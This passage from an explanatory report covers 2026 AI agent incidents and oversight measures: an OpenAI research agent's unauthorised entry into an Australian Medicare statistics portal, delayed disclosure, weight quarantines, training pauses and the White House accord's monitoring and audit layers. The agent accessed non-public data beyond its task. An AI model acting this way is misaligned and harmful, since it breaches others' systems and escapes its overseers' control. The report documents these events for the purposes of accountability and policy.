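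Six days allowed only a partial investigation, and a company can still decide how much outsiders see. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for investigators to have much deeper access, including being able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff.

### The Australian Medicare portal

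Nobody noticed an earlier incident while it was happening. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages released in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

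OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after searching through records of past agent runs. It took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email arrived on 10 September in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

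The harm seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But no one could have limited the harm by interrupting the agent, because it had stopped long before anyone knew what it was doing.

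Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to disclose the breach because it wanted to understand the facts first. He now thinks it is better to warn people with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The Australian government is considering requiring companies to report such incidents, a requirement OpenAI says it would welcome.

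The log made it possible to discover the breach, but only after an expensive search. According to Information Age, OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on reviewing around 50 petabytes of data, and it has notified over 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Few companies could afford such a search. The rest would have to check their logs while the agents are working, or accept that they may never learn what the agents did.

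### Pausing and withdrawing whole models

When many agents run on the same model, stopping them one at a time may not be enough. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the unreleased model that had driven most of the attack. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when the company published its account on 26 August.

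Pausing training stops a model from learning more but doesn't affect copies already in use. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on the developer's own servers by cutting off access, but this doesn't work if it has published the weights. If 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and the developer then finds a dangerous fault, it can take down the download page, publish a warning and offer a safer version, but it can't delete their copies or make anyone switch.

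The July incident also shows why people value that independence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked requests that contained the attackers' commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. An attacker could use such a model just as freely. Publishing weights is irreversible, so any human approval has to come first.

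OpenAI says its response has caused significant costs and delays, and it expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon. A company that pauses alone therefore improves safety only to a limited extent and may lose customers. Coordinated pauses carry legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

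Some researchers propose an international agreement that would stop countries from racing to build AI far more capable than people. They accept that it would mean giving up useful systems, and that inspections might expose sensitive information. Under an agreement, countries could stop with less risk of falling behind, because their rivals would have to stop too. The agreement would work only if governments could detect a country that kept training in secret, and it couldn't recall model weights that were already public.

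### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a much weaker arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of control:

- controls to monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to gain unintended access to other systems
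- an internal team to check that those controls work and that the company fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the reports

Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise the companies and doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The accord also sets no conditions under which a company must pause training, withdraw a model or ask a person before an agent acts. A company could satisfy all four layers and still let an evaluation continue after an alert like the one on 27 June, although an auditor might later criticise the decision.

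Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it a way "to win safely". Two Australian law professors were more critical, according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney said the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety". Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned that self-regulation could produce "only minimal safeguards".

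Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that several signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already committed to independent evaluators. The accord therefore adds less to their commitments than it seems to. Its main effect may be political, because officials in the Trump administration had previously distrusted the groups best placed to do such evaluations.

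The accord says it may make sense to turn its measures into law over time. As of late October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes similar requirements for risk management, company governance and outside evaluation. Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

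On 3 December, members of that task force met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by that date to review compliance, so some committees may meet before the standards are in place.
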